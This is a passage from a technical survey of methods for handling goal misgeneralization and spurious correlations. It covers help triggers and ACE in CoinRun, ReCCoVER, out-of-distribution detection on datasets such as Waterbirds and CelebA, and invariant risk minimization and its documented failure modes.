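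The newer study found no trigger that reliably beats the old ones. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random, with a tuned probability, again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Output-based triggers significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of the 2024 result. A policy trained under the test conditions, like the skylines, did substantially better than the best practical method in 10 environments. On one packing task for the robot arm, even the weakest such policy scored 0.83, while the best practical methods scored 0.73.

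It also doesn't repeat the moved-coin test. Its version of CoinRun trains the agent on easy levels and tests it on hard ones, which mainly challenges the agent's skill. An agent facing an unfamiliar gap may well be unsure of its next move, in which case its output is a useful signal. In Climber, another of the games, output-based triggers did about as well as policies trained under the test conditions, and Danesh and colleagues report that these triggers passed control to the expert at new kinds of gaps.

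Danesh and colleagues chose each trigger's threshold by simulating deployment on training levels, where a half-trained copy of the agent stood in for the agent and the finished agent stood in for the expert. This worked well in most environments, but in CoinRun and one other, thresholds chosen under the real test conditions did notably better. The simulation would be a poor guide for a moved coin because both agents would have learned on levels where running right earns the reward. It would therefore tune the threshold to detect lapses of skill, not the pursuit of a wrong goal.

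One result is relevant to the missing coin. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies trained under the test conditions did better when they received raw observations than when they received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that another policy can easily extract.

### Two candidate rewards from unlabelled levels

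None of these triggers changes the agent's policy. The ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) agent in *CoinRun* instead keeps learning in the new levels, without receiving any reward there. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, R₀ and R₁. Both fit the training data, but R₀ rewards reaching the right end of the level and R₁ rewards getting the coin.

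The researchers then tried two methods. In the first, a "prudent" agent maximized the average of R₀ and R₁, so it went for both the coin and the wall. In the second, a person looked at two images, one that scored highly under R₀ and one under R₁, and picked the one that showed success. That answer selected R₁, and the agent trained on R₁ for another 100,000 steps in the new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above baseline |
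|---|---|---|
| Baseline that moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline takes no account of the coin, and the standard agent's extra 3.63 points may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. With 50,000 test levels per trained agent, the sampling error is only about 0.2 points, but the paper gives no spread across training runs. It also doesn't report how an agent trained on the true reward would do in these levels, so we can't tell how many of the coins ACE missed were within reach. The recordings do suggest a change of goal. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent went back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

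The paper describes ACE as using no new reward information. This is true of the prudent agent, but in the other version the person's answer gives one bit of information about the reward. One bit was enough because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two, one of them correct. That narrowing is the hard part, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE does it because the algorithm is proprietary, so others can't repeat the experiment from the paper alone. Aligned AI, the Oxford start-up that owns the algorithm, also had a commercial interest in the result. Its founders, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, were among the researchers, and Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported that the company had a patent pending and had recently raised $730,000.

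A version of the method became public two years later. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, apply ACE to image and text classifiers, with part of the funding from Aligned AI. Two classifiers learn the same labelled training data and also receive unlabelled data from the new conditions. At each training step, ACE finds the k unlabelled inputs on which the first classifier is most inclined to answer 0 and the second 1, and trains both to give those answers with more confidence:

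L = (1/k) Σ [ ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂) ]

Here ℓ(y | x, θ) is the negative log-probability that the classifier with parameters θ assigns to answer y for input x. A second term does the same with the answers swapped, and the usual training loss keeps both classifiers accurate on the labelled data. In the coin game, the labels would mark which frames show success. If one classifier relies slightly more on the wall and the other slightly more on the coin, training on frames that show only one of the two will make the classifiers disagree more.

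The user has to supply a lower bound on how often the two concepts disagree in the new data. With 1,000 unlabelled frames and a bound of 10%, ACE trains the classifiers to disagree on 50 frames in each direction. If the wall and the coin disagree in only 20 frames, training pushes the classifiers to disagree on 80 more, and they may end up relying on an irrelevant feature. In the experiments, a bound of 50% worked best when the concepts disagreed at least that often, and poorly when they disagreed less. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the classifiers may disagree about unrelated features even with a suitable bound. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* likewise finds that two related methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

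More capable agents might not need such a method. In a comment on *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, the ACE team's announcement, a reader argues that any AI able to do science would recognize that its evidence fits two goals equally well, and would then run an experiment or ask a person. The argument is plausible for an agent that infers its goal from evidence and remains open to correction. The standard CoinRun agent instead follows a fixed rule from images to moves and keeps no hypotheses to compare. Even a more capable agent could recognize the ambiguity and still pursue the goal it acquired in training.

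### Altering the state before deployment

A developer can also search for the fault in advance, without relying on a signal from the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, adapt the mask method of de Haan and colleagues to reinforcement learning. The mask search looked for one set of causes for the whole task, but Gajcin and Dusparic let the relevant features vary from state to state. In their example of a medical system, arm pain should affect the treatment of an arm injury but not that of a heart attack. The procedure has five steps:

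1. Find the critical states, which are those with a higher predicted value than every state the agent can reach from them in one action.
2. Train the masked network, which gives a policy for each subset of the features.
3. In each critical state s, set one feature f to a new value v, written do(f → v; s). Keep the altered state only if it is rare in the agent's experience. A state seen n times has novelty 1/√n, or 1 if it is new, and the threshold is 0.9, so only states seen at most once qualify.
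4. From each altered state, run the agent's policy and the masked policies for a few steps. If a masked policy earns much more than the agent's, report causal confusion.
5. Examine the reported cases by hand to decide where the agent should use different features.

The comparison in step 4 separates confusion from impossibility. An altered state may put the goal out of reach, but then every policy fails.

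Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on a taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination on a 5-by-5 grid. They added a passenger descriptor that correlated with the destination, then randomized the destination feature during training so that the policy had to rely on the descriptor. ReCCoVER examined 16 critical states, with about nine alterations each, and reported confusion in four, the drop-offs at the four possible destinations. The policy failed there if the destination changed but the descriptor didn't. ReCCoVER reported no confusion at the pickups, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

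In the second test, a car had learned to copy the vehicle ahead and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER detected this fault in the altered state where the light is red but the vehicle ahead drives on. After Gajcin and Dusparic retrained both policies on the features ReCCoVER recommended, it detected no confusion in either policy.

Since the researchers had planted both faults, these tests don't show how well the method finds faults that nobody suspects. The taxi's state has only five features and the car's has six, each with a clear meaning. Even so, the researchers searched only a few subsets chosen by hand, 4 of the 32 possible for the taxi and 3 of the 64 for the car. They ran the policies for three steps in the taxi task and one in the traffic task, so they would miss a mistake that takes longer to affect the reward.

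To apply the method to CoinRun, a developer would first have to turn the image into features such as "position of the coin" and "position of the wall". The developer could then move the coin by hand and see whether a policy that ignores the wall does better. But a developer who lists those two features separately has already guessed much of what the test is meant to find out.

If a policy is simple enough, a person may be able to find the fault by reading it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method whose policies are decision trees, which can be read as a series of questions about the state. In a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, the tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that one layout rather than to look for the goal. Tests confirmed this when the agent got stuck after the goal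 and the lava were moved.

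## Photographs with correlated backgrounds and detectors that miss novel objects

The help triggers in CoinRun had a hard task, because moving the coin only rearranges familiar objects. Noticing an object that never appeared in training should be easier. Research on this task, known as out-of-distribution detection, mostly uses photographs. A classifier learns to sort images into a few classes, and a detector decides whether a new image belongs to any of them.

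### From a score to an error rate

A detector computes a score S(x) that is high for familiar images, so it is a novelty score with the sign reversed. It accepts the image if S(x) is at least some threshold λ. Output-based detectors compute the score from the classifier's logits. The simplest one, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the probability of the likeliest class. The energy score uses

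S(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

where fₖ(x) is the logit for class k. Logits of 8 and 0 give an MSP of 99.97% and an energy score of about 8. Logits of 2 and −6 give the same MSP, because only their difference matters, but an energy score of about 2. The energy score therefore responds to a general drop in the logits, which MSP ignores.

Feature-based detectors use a network's features, the values it computes in the layers before the output. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, records the mean and spread of these features for each class, then measures how far a new image's features lie from the nearest class mean relative to that spread.

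To compare detectors, researchers usually set the threshold λ so that each detector accepts 95% of familiar images. FPR95 is the share of novel images it also accepts at that threshold. If a detector accepts 950 of 1,000 familiar images and 742 of 1,000 novel ones, its FPR95 is 74.2%. A perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0%, and a random one has 95%. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random novel one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

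### Waterbirds without the birds

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, controlled how strongly the class correlated with an irrelevant feature in their classifiers' training data. In the Waterbirds dataset, each image combines a bird with a background of land or water, and the classifier distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. The correlation r is the share of waterbirds on water, which equals the share of landbirds on land. At r = 0.5, the background is uncorrelated with the class.

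The researchers then tested the energy score on two kinds of novel image. The first kind is landscapes without birds, which have the familiar land or water backgrounds. The second is unrelated images, such as photographs of house numbers, with neither birds nor those backgrounds. The table gives the FPR95 for each kind, with the unrelated images averaged over three test sets.

| Correlation r | Birdless landscapes | Unrelated images |
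|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.89% | 19.20% |
| 0.7 | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| 0.9 | 74.39% | 51.32% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation severely worsens detection of both kinds of novel image. The evidence is better for unrelated images, where the error rate more than doubles. For birdless landscapes, the total rise is only slightly larger than the standard deviation across the four training runs. Detectors miss 60% of these landscapes even when the background doesn't predict the class, so the correlation can't be the only reason.

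A simpler dataset, ColorMNIST, shows the effect of correlation more clearly. The classifier distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 on backgrounds of four colors, and the novel images show other digits on the same colors. FPR95 rose from 5.40% when color and digit were independent to 30.45% when each digit appeared on one of its two usual colors 90% of the time.

The third dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. The classifier has to distinguish grey hair from other hair, and 82.9% of the grey-haired people in training are men. The novel images that share this correlate show bald men, who have no hair to classify. FPR95 was 71.28% on these images, compared with 13.94% on unrelated ones.

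### Why the background passes for the bird

The classifier labelled 93.9% of the birdless water scenes as waterbirds, 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds, and 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired. An output-based detector has no basis for rejecting an image if the correlate alone can produce a confident answer.

Ming and colleagues also prove that this can happen to a classifier whose rule works equally well in every training environment. In their model, the class y is +1 or −1. The features of the bird follow a normal distribution with mean yμ_inv, which is the same in every environment. The background features have mean yμₑ and variance σₑ², both of which depend on the environment e. If there are at least as many background features as environments, and the means μₑ are linearly independent, then some direction p satisfies

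p·μₑ / σₑ² = β in every environment e

The combination p·zₑ of the background features zₑ therefore predicts the class the same way in every environment, even if no single background feature does. Suppose blue water separates the classes only in the first environment and reeds separate them only in the second, with means (2, 0) and (0, 2) and a variance of 1. For p = (1, 1)/√2, β is √2 in both environments.

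Now take a novel image whose object gives no information about the class. The classifier's probability for "waterbird" is

P(y = 1) = logistic(2β p·zₑ + log(η / (1 − η)))

where η is the share of waterbirds in training. In the example, if the classes are equally common, a typical waterbird background (2, 0) gives logistic(4), or 98%, without any bird. More extreme backgrounds can push the probability as close to 100% as one likes.

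The theorem proves that such images exist, but not that they are common. It also covers only the classifier's output, so it doesn't explain why feature-based detectors miss novel objects too. For CelebA, a plot shows that the features of bald men lie between those of the two hair classes and partly overlap with them, which may explain why these detectors miss bald men.

The next table compares five detectors. ODIN refines MSP by softening the probabilities and slightly altering the image first. The Gram detector checks whether features occur together as they did in training. In each pair of FPR95 values, the first is for novel images that share the familiar correlate and the second is for unrelated images.

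| Detector | Based on | ColorMNIST | Waterbirds, r = 0.7 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Outputs | 42.99 / 3.15 | 74.68 / 47.53 | 83.70 / 22.60 |
| ODIN | Outputs | 38.06 / 1.88 | 77.25 / 34.06 | 81.07 / 11.49 |
| Energy | Outputs | 30.45 / 7.65 | 74.22 / 37.35 | 71.28 / 13.94 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 14.97 / 0.04 | 69.35 / 0.80 | 78.75 / 2.33 |
| Gram | Features | 4.33 / 0.05 | 58.25 / 0.65 | 81.21 / 3.11 |

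Feature-based detectors catch nearly all the unrelated images, but on both photographic datasets they accept more than half of the images that share the correlate. According to the paper's text, the Mahalanobis detector gives the clearest improvement on images that share the correlate, but in the paper's table Gram does better on ColorMNIST and Waterbirds, and energy does better on CelebA. Five methods that train the classifier to be invariant across environments barely help, with an FPR95 between 68.77% and 72.43% on CelebA.

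### Dropping the features that change most

If a detector had data from several environments, it could try to ignore whatever changes between them. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023), in *Environment-biased Feature Ranking for Novelty Detection Robustness*, propose a method for detecting new content while ignoring new style. A detector that has seen photographs and paintings of fruit, for instance, should accept a sketch of a banana but reject a laptop. The method has four steps:

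1. Run the training images through a pretrained network, which converts each image into a list of features.
2. For each feature, compare its distributions in every pair of training environments using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the values must move to turn one distribution into the other.
3. Average these distances to get the feature's score.
4. Drop the features with the highest scores, and fit an ordinary novelty detector to the rest.

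The method requires an environment label for each image, but not a class label. COCOShift, the dataset built to test the method, consists of cut-out objects placed on photographs of landscapes. Training uses five kinds of landscape, such as forest and mountain, and the main test uses four others, such as lake and seaside. The strength of the correlation between objects and landscapes can be adjusted.

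The first paper reports gains of up to 6%, and a fuller one, *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023), reports gains of up to 8%. On the version of COCOShift with 95% correlation, a nearest-neighbor detector's AUROC rose from 79.8% to 85.1% when it used only 30% of the features. Two other detectors did not improve.

The largest gain, 8.0 points of AUROC, only brought one detector from worse than chance (41.9%) to chance (49.9%). It came from dropping 95% of the features on a dataset of satellite photographs. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, drawings and other kinds of picture, no detector gained more than 1.0 point.

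The ranking seems to find background features. When the researchers extracted features separately from the object and the background, then mixed the two lists, the highest-scoring 40% all came from the background. However, the first paper found that a strong correlation in the data used for ranking made detection worse, while the second found that it made detection better.

### When the changeable feature is the cause

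The method assumes that style changes more between environments than content does, so the features that change most are irrelevant. Smeu and colleagues consider this common sense, and it is reasonable if the same objects appear in every landscape in similar proportions. But a true cause can also vary between environments, so a feature that changes a lot may still be relevant.

Suppose the coin game gives 10 points for every coin, and the training levels come from two environments. Poor levels contain one or two coins and rich levels contain five or six, with both numbers equally likely in each environment. The end wall is always grey, with the same slight variation in shade in both environments. The Wasserstein distance between the environments is 4 for the number of coins and 0 for the shade of the wall. The method therefore drops the number of coins, which causes reward, and keeps the shade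 of the wall, which doesn't. The resulting detector accepts a level with fifty coins or none, but raises an alarm if the wall is green.

The ranking fails here because it checks whether the distribution of a feature, P(feature), is stable rather than whether the feature's relation to reward, P(reward | feature), is stable. Each coin brings 10 points in both environments, so the reward mechanism is unchanged even though its input varies. The ranking also can't remove a correlate that is the same in every training environment, such as the wall.

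### Newer detectors and larger encoders

In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) tested 12 detectors on pretrained image encoders, mostly without training the encoders further. Their own detector, SPROD, averages the features of each class into a prototype. It then gives separate prototypes to training images that lie closer to the wrong class's prototype, such as a waterbird on land that resembles a landbird. An image's score depends on its distance to the nearest prototype. The table shows FPR95 with the ResNet-50 encoder for novel images that share a familiar correlate.

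| Dataset | Novel images | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, r = 0.9 | Birdless landscapes | 87.9% | 49.2% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| CelebA, blond or other hair | Bald men | 98.7% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| UrbanCars | Usual background and objects, no car | 97.3% | 39.0% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | Animals left out of training | 83.8% | 93.0% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
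| Spurious ImageNet | Bird feeders without birds, and similar | 74.1% | 90.5% | 70.4% | 58.0% |

Waterbirds is nearly solved, but the new detector explains only part of the improvement since 2021, because a simple nearest-neighbor method does almost as well. The 2021 results aren't directly comparable, since Ming and colleagues trained their networks on the correlated images. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained the encoder on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, especially for feature-based methods. Not training the encoder on Waterbirds may therefore account for much of the improvement.

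On CelebA, all four detectors have an FPR95 close to the 95% expected from random scores. SPROD's FPR95 stayed above 91% with all ten encoders. CelebA's labels are noisy, and a general-purpose encoder may represent much about a face but little about missing hair.

Newer encoders help on average, but not reliably. Across the five datasets, SPROD's mean FPR95 was 53.1% with ResNet-18, 35.2% with the newer ConvNeXt-B and 55.1% with DeiT-B. With ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbor method still did much worse on images that share a correlate, with a mean FPR95 of 58.4%, than on unrelated images, where it was 0.1%.

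Smeu and colleagues also tried encoders trained on images paired with text. On COCOShift with 95% correlation, the nearest-neighbor detector reached an AUROC of 94.5% with CLIP and 96.7% with BLIP-2. Dropping features added at most 0.4 points. But on the satellite photographs, both encoders did worse than the older ResNet-34.

Size alone doesn't determine how much an encoder relies on correlates. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) found that the training method substantially affects this reliance, even with the same architecture. *SpurLens* (2025) found effects of spurious correlations in the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text. Both results concern recognition, not novelty detection.

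### From photographs to an agent's screen

The problem of shared backgrounds should carry over to agents. Most of a CoinRun frame is familiar scenery, and if the network relies on it, a new object may barely change the network's outputs or features. The results on photographs also suggest that measuring novelty with a separate pretrained encoder, instead of the agent's own features, could help. None of the CoinRun triggers did this.

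The advantage of feature-based detectors is less likely to carry over, because the two studies of help triggers reached opposite results. The usual threshold is also too loose for an agent that receives a stream of frames. A detector that rejects 5% of familiar frames raises about five false alarms in an ordinary 100-frame episode.

None of these experiments tests the equivalent of a moved coin. A landscape without birds corresponds to a level with the wall but no coin, whereas a moved coin breaks the usual correlation, as a waterbird on land does. In the photographic benchmarks, that waterbird counts as familiar, so a detector that flags it is scored as wrong, although the same alarm would be correct for an agent that has learned to run to the wall.

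## Finding causes by comparing environments, from coloured digits to rewards

A method can look for features whose relation to the target stays the same across environments, rather than dropping features whose distribution changes, as Smeu and colleagues do. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) based invariant causal prediction on this idea. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) describe its main assumption, which is that interventions make the environments differ but none of them affects the mechanism that produces the target from its direct causes. A predictor that uses exactly those causes therefore works the same way in every environment.

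The method tries every subset of the variables. For each one, it fits a separate regression in each environment and keeps the subset if the residuals, or prediction errors, have the same distribution in all of them (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, *Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2019).

Suppose two designers build levels for the coin game. The first leaves the coin out of 10% of levels, and the second leaves it out of 30%. In both sets, the agent reaches the wall in 60% of episodes and touches the coin whenever there is one at the wall.

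| Features used | Average reward, first designer | Average reward, second designer | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 4.2 | No |
| Wall | 9 with the wall, 0 without | 7 with the wall, 0 without | No |
| Coin | 10 with the coin, 0 without | 10 with the coin, 0 without | Yes |
| Coin and wall | 10 with the coin, 0 without | 10 with the coin, 0 without | Yes |

Two subsets pass. The coin is the only variable they share, so it is the only one that this comparison supports as a cause.

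Even thirty variables have over a billion subsets, and de Haan and colleagues faced the same difficulty in Pong. The method also handles only linear models and assumes that the observed variables are themselves causes and effects, an assumption that fits pixels poorly.

### A cause, a target and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues use three variables to show where existing methods fail:

X₁ := noise with variance σ²

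Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ causes the target Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y, as the brake light is an effect of braking. The training data come from two environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. Least-squares regression gives these weights:

| Regression | Weight | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On X₁ alone | X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| On X₂ alone | X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
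| On both | X₁ | 1/11 | 1/21 |
| On both | X₂ | 10/11 | 20/21 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. To see where the joint weights come from, suppose we already know X₁. Then the only unknown part of Y is its noise, which has variance σ². The difference X₂ − X₁ is that noise plus a second noise term with variance 1, so the best estimate of Y's noise is σ²/(σ² + 1) times the difference. Adding this estimate to X₁ gives weights of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂.

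Ordinary training pools the data and minimizes the average error, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). With equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. The resulting predictor has a mean squared error below 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for a predictor that uses only X₁. But if someone sets X₂ to a million, the pooled predictor is wrong by more than 900,000, while the predictor that uses only X₁ works as well as before.

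Minimizing the error in the worst environment doesn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the errors. Invariant causal prediction rejects the true cause here because the residuals of the regression on X₁ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

Another common approach is to find features with the same distribution in every environment. It fails because the variance of the cause, X₁, doubles from one environment to the other. The variance of a linear feature aX₁ + bX₂ is σ²[(a + b)² + b²] + b², which depends on σ² unless a and b are both zero, so no other linear feature has the same distribution in both environments. Matching distributions therefore removes the cause X₁ along with the effect X₂.

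### The IRM objective and its penalty

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a function w, called the classifier even in regression, turns the features into a prediction. Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. The objective is

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower Rᵉ than w

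The sum favours accurate prediction, and the constraint requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment, given the features. For the usual error measures, this means the average target for given features, E[Y | Φ(X)], is the same in every environment where those features occur. If Φ keeps only X₁, a weight of 1 is optimal in both environments. If Φ keeps both variables, the optimal weights are 1/11 and 10/11 in one environment and 1/21 and 20/21 in the other, so no classifier satisfies the constraint.

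Each constraint is an optimization problem of its own, which makes the objective very hard to solve for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ] over Φ

Φ is now the whole predictor, and w is a dummy number that multiplies its output. The gradient ∇_w measures how the error in environment e would change if we scaled all the outputs slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero, the scale is already right for that environment. The penalty is the square of this gradient, weighted by λ. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ordinary training.

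In the three-variable example, the penalty works as intended. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the gradient is zero when

σ²[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b² = 0

This can hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. That leaves predicting zero or predicting X₁, and predicting X₁ makes the error term smaller.

That result requires a large λ. The pooled predictor has a total error of 1.9 and a total penalty of 0.69λ, while the predictor X₁ has an error of 30 and no penalty, so X₁ has the lower total only if λ exceeds about 41. We can calculate this threshold here because we know the equations, but Kamath, Tangella and colleagues note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that there is no known principled way to choose λ in general.

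### Digits whose color predicts the label

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits. They built each image in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with probability 0.25.
3. Color the digit red or green to match the final label, but use the wrong color with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test.

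The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The color agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A predictor that ignores color can expect at most 75% accuracy.

| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
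| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

IRMv1 lost about 17 points of accuracy in training and gained about 50 in the test. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network given images without color, even though no one had specified color as the feature to ignore.

The comparison favors IRMv1, though, because according to Kamath and colleagues, its settings were originally chosen by its accuracy in both the training and test environments, while those for ordinary training were set arbitrarily. They reran the task with 100 random settings for each method, using squared error, and IRMv1 still did clearly better in the test overall. But the IRMv1 network that best met its own training objective had a notably higher test error than a predictor that always outputs zero. A developer without access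 to the test environment would face this problem.

### More environments than spurious dimensions

Colored MNIST has two training environments and one spurious feature, and theory suggests that this ratio matters. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyze the same kind of model that Ming and colleagues used for waterbirds. They call features like those of the bird "invariant" and features like those of the background "environmental". If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor as long as there are more environments than environmental dimensions. With the same number or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

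The blue water and reeds from the previous section show why. Their sum passed as invariant in two environments, with β = 1.41. In a third environment where both features separate the classes, with means (2, 2), the sum gives β = 2.83, so it no longer passes as invariant, and no other combination of the two does either. Each new environment adds an equation that a spurious combination has to satisfy, but having more background features makes the equations easier to satisfy. For complex data such as images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more environmental features than environments.

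Arjovsky and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models. It requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent features it keeps. With 100 input dimensions, that means more than 199 environments when r is 1 and more than 100 when r is 10. They call this pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models.

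In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can come close to the optimum of the penalized objective and still be badly wrong. On the training distribution, it behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor. In an environment whose mean is far enough from the training means, it gives the same answer as an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input. If the correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem holds even with unlimited data from each environment. It doesn't establish how often training would find such a predictor, but the objective does little to rule it out.

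Fokoué (2026) is more optimistic. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* claims that any solution to the IRM objective recovers the causal features, provided the environments are diverse enough to "span the do-distribution". In practice, this requires data collected under a wide enough range of interventions. The proof mainly cites Arjovsky and colleagues, whose own recovery theorem covers only the linear case.

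The claim is consistent with the theorem on non-linear models, because IRM fails there only if the training environments leave much of the space of possible environments uncovered, and Fokoué assumes they don't. His example is a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from several hospitals, where image resolution correlates with disease in one hospital but not in another. Comparing those hospitals could show that resolution is only a correlate, but it couldn't expose a spurious feature that accompanies the disease in all of them.

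Stability across the training environments also doesn't prove that a feature causes reward. Suppose the coin game flashes "+10" on the screen after every coin. The flash predicts reward equally well in every level, so it passes the test, although it is an effect of reward. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant under all valid interventions only if it uses just the target's causal parents, but those interventions include switching on the flash by hand, which never happened in training.

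### What the practical penalty fails to check

Another problem is specific to IRMv1. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to one bit for the digit, one bit for the color, and a label of +1 or −1. In their example, the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The color disagrees with the label 20% of the time in the first training environment and 25% in the second.

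The table shows what each method predicts when the digit indicates +1. "Linear IRM" is the predictor that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows without limit. The last two columns give the true average label, which follows from the stated probabilities.

| Color | Ordinary training | Full IRM | Linear IRM | True average, first environment | True average, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also indicates +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
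| Indicates −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Full IRM ignores the color. Linear IRM depends on it even more than ordinary training does, yet its penalty is exactly zero. The penalty only tests whether multiplying every output by the same factor would reduce the error in either environment. Here it wouldn't, because the predictions are too high when the two bits agree and too low when they conflict, and these errors balance. Full IRM allows a separate correction for each output, which would show that a prediction of 0.29 goes with an average label of 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other.

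When the color becomes wrong 90% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for linear IRM. More training environments don't help if the color is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them. With real images and neural networks, the damage was smaller, and IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues also show that exact invariance is fragile. In another version of the example, with three environments, linear IRM learned the right predictor. When they changed the probabilities by at most 0.005, as sampling might, it learned to predict zero.

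Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure to the fact that IRM compares environments only indirectly. IRM requires each environment to match a shared function of the output, and IRMv1 replaces that function with an average that itself varies between environments. Their alternative, MRI, requires the average output for each label to be the same in every environment. The practical version compares the average of output × label across environments. They prove that it removes every spurious dimension in linear problems if the environments are varied enough and outnumber those dimensions, and they report that it strongly outperforms IRMv1 on images.

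MRI assumes labels have the same distribution in all environments, which often isn't true of rewards. In the three-variable example, the average of X₁ × Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI would reject the true cause. The same could happen in the coin game if the agent succeeded in 600 of 1,000 episodes in one environment and in 200 of 1,000 in the other.

### When ordinary training does as well

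IRM improves on ordinary training only for certain kinds of correlate. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods. Under covariate shift, where the average target for a given input stays the same, both converge on the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. If a correlate is instead an effect of the target, or shares a hidden cause with it, ordinary training keeps using the correlate even with unlimited data. IRM comes close to the right predictor in the paper's linear and polynomial models, given enough environments.

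They tested this with four versions of Colored MNIST. IRM did much better in three of them: the original, where the label determines the color; one where a hidden cause links the two; and one that combines both. In the fourth, the color correlated with the label only because of how the researchers selected the images, and neither method was clearly better.

A hand-coded reward that depends only on what is on the screen belongs to the covariate-shift case, as with the two designers' levels at the start of this section. The reward there is always 10 with the coin and 0 without it, so either designer's levels are enough to refute the wall rule, and ordinary training could learn to rely on the coin from either set. IRM is more promising for human ratings, because a user's hidden purpose may affect both the rating and some feature of the answer.

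Results on realistic tasks have been disappointing. Kamath and colleagues cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, first published in 2020, in which ordinary training with current networks and data augmentation generalized to new environments as well as state-of-the-art methods did.

### Rewards from experts who differ

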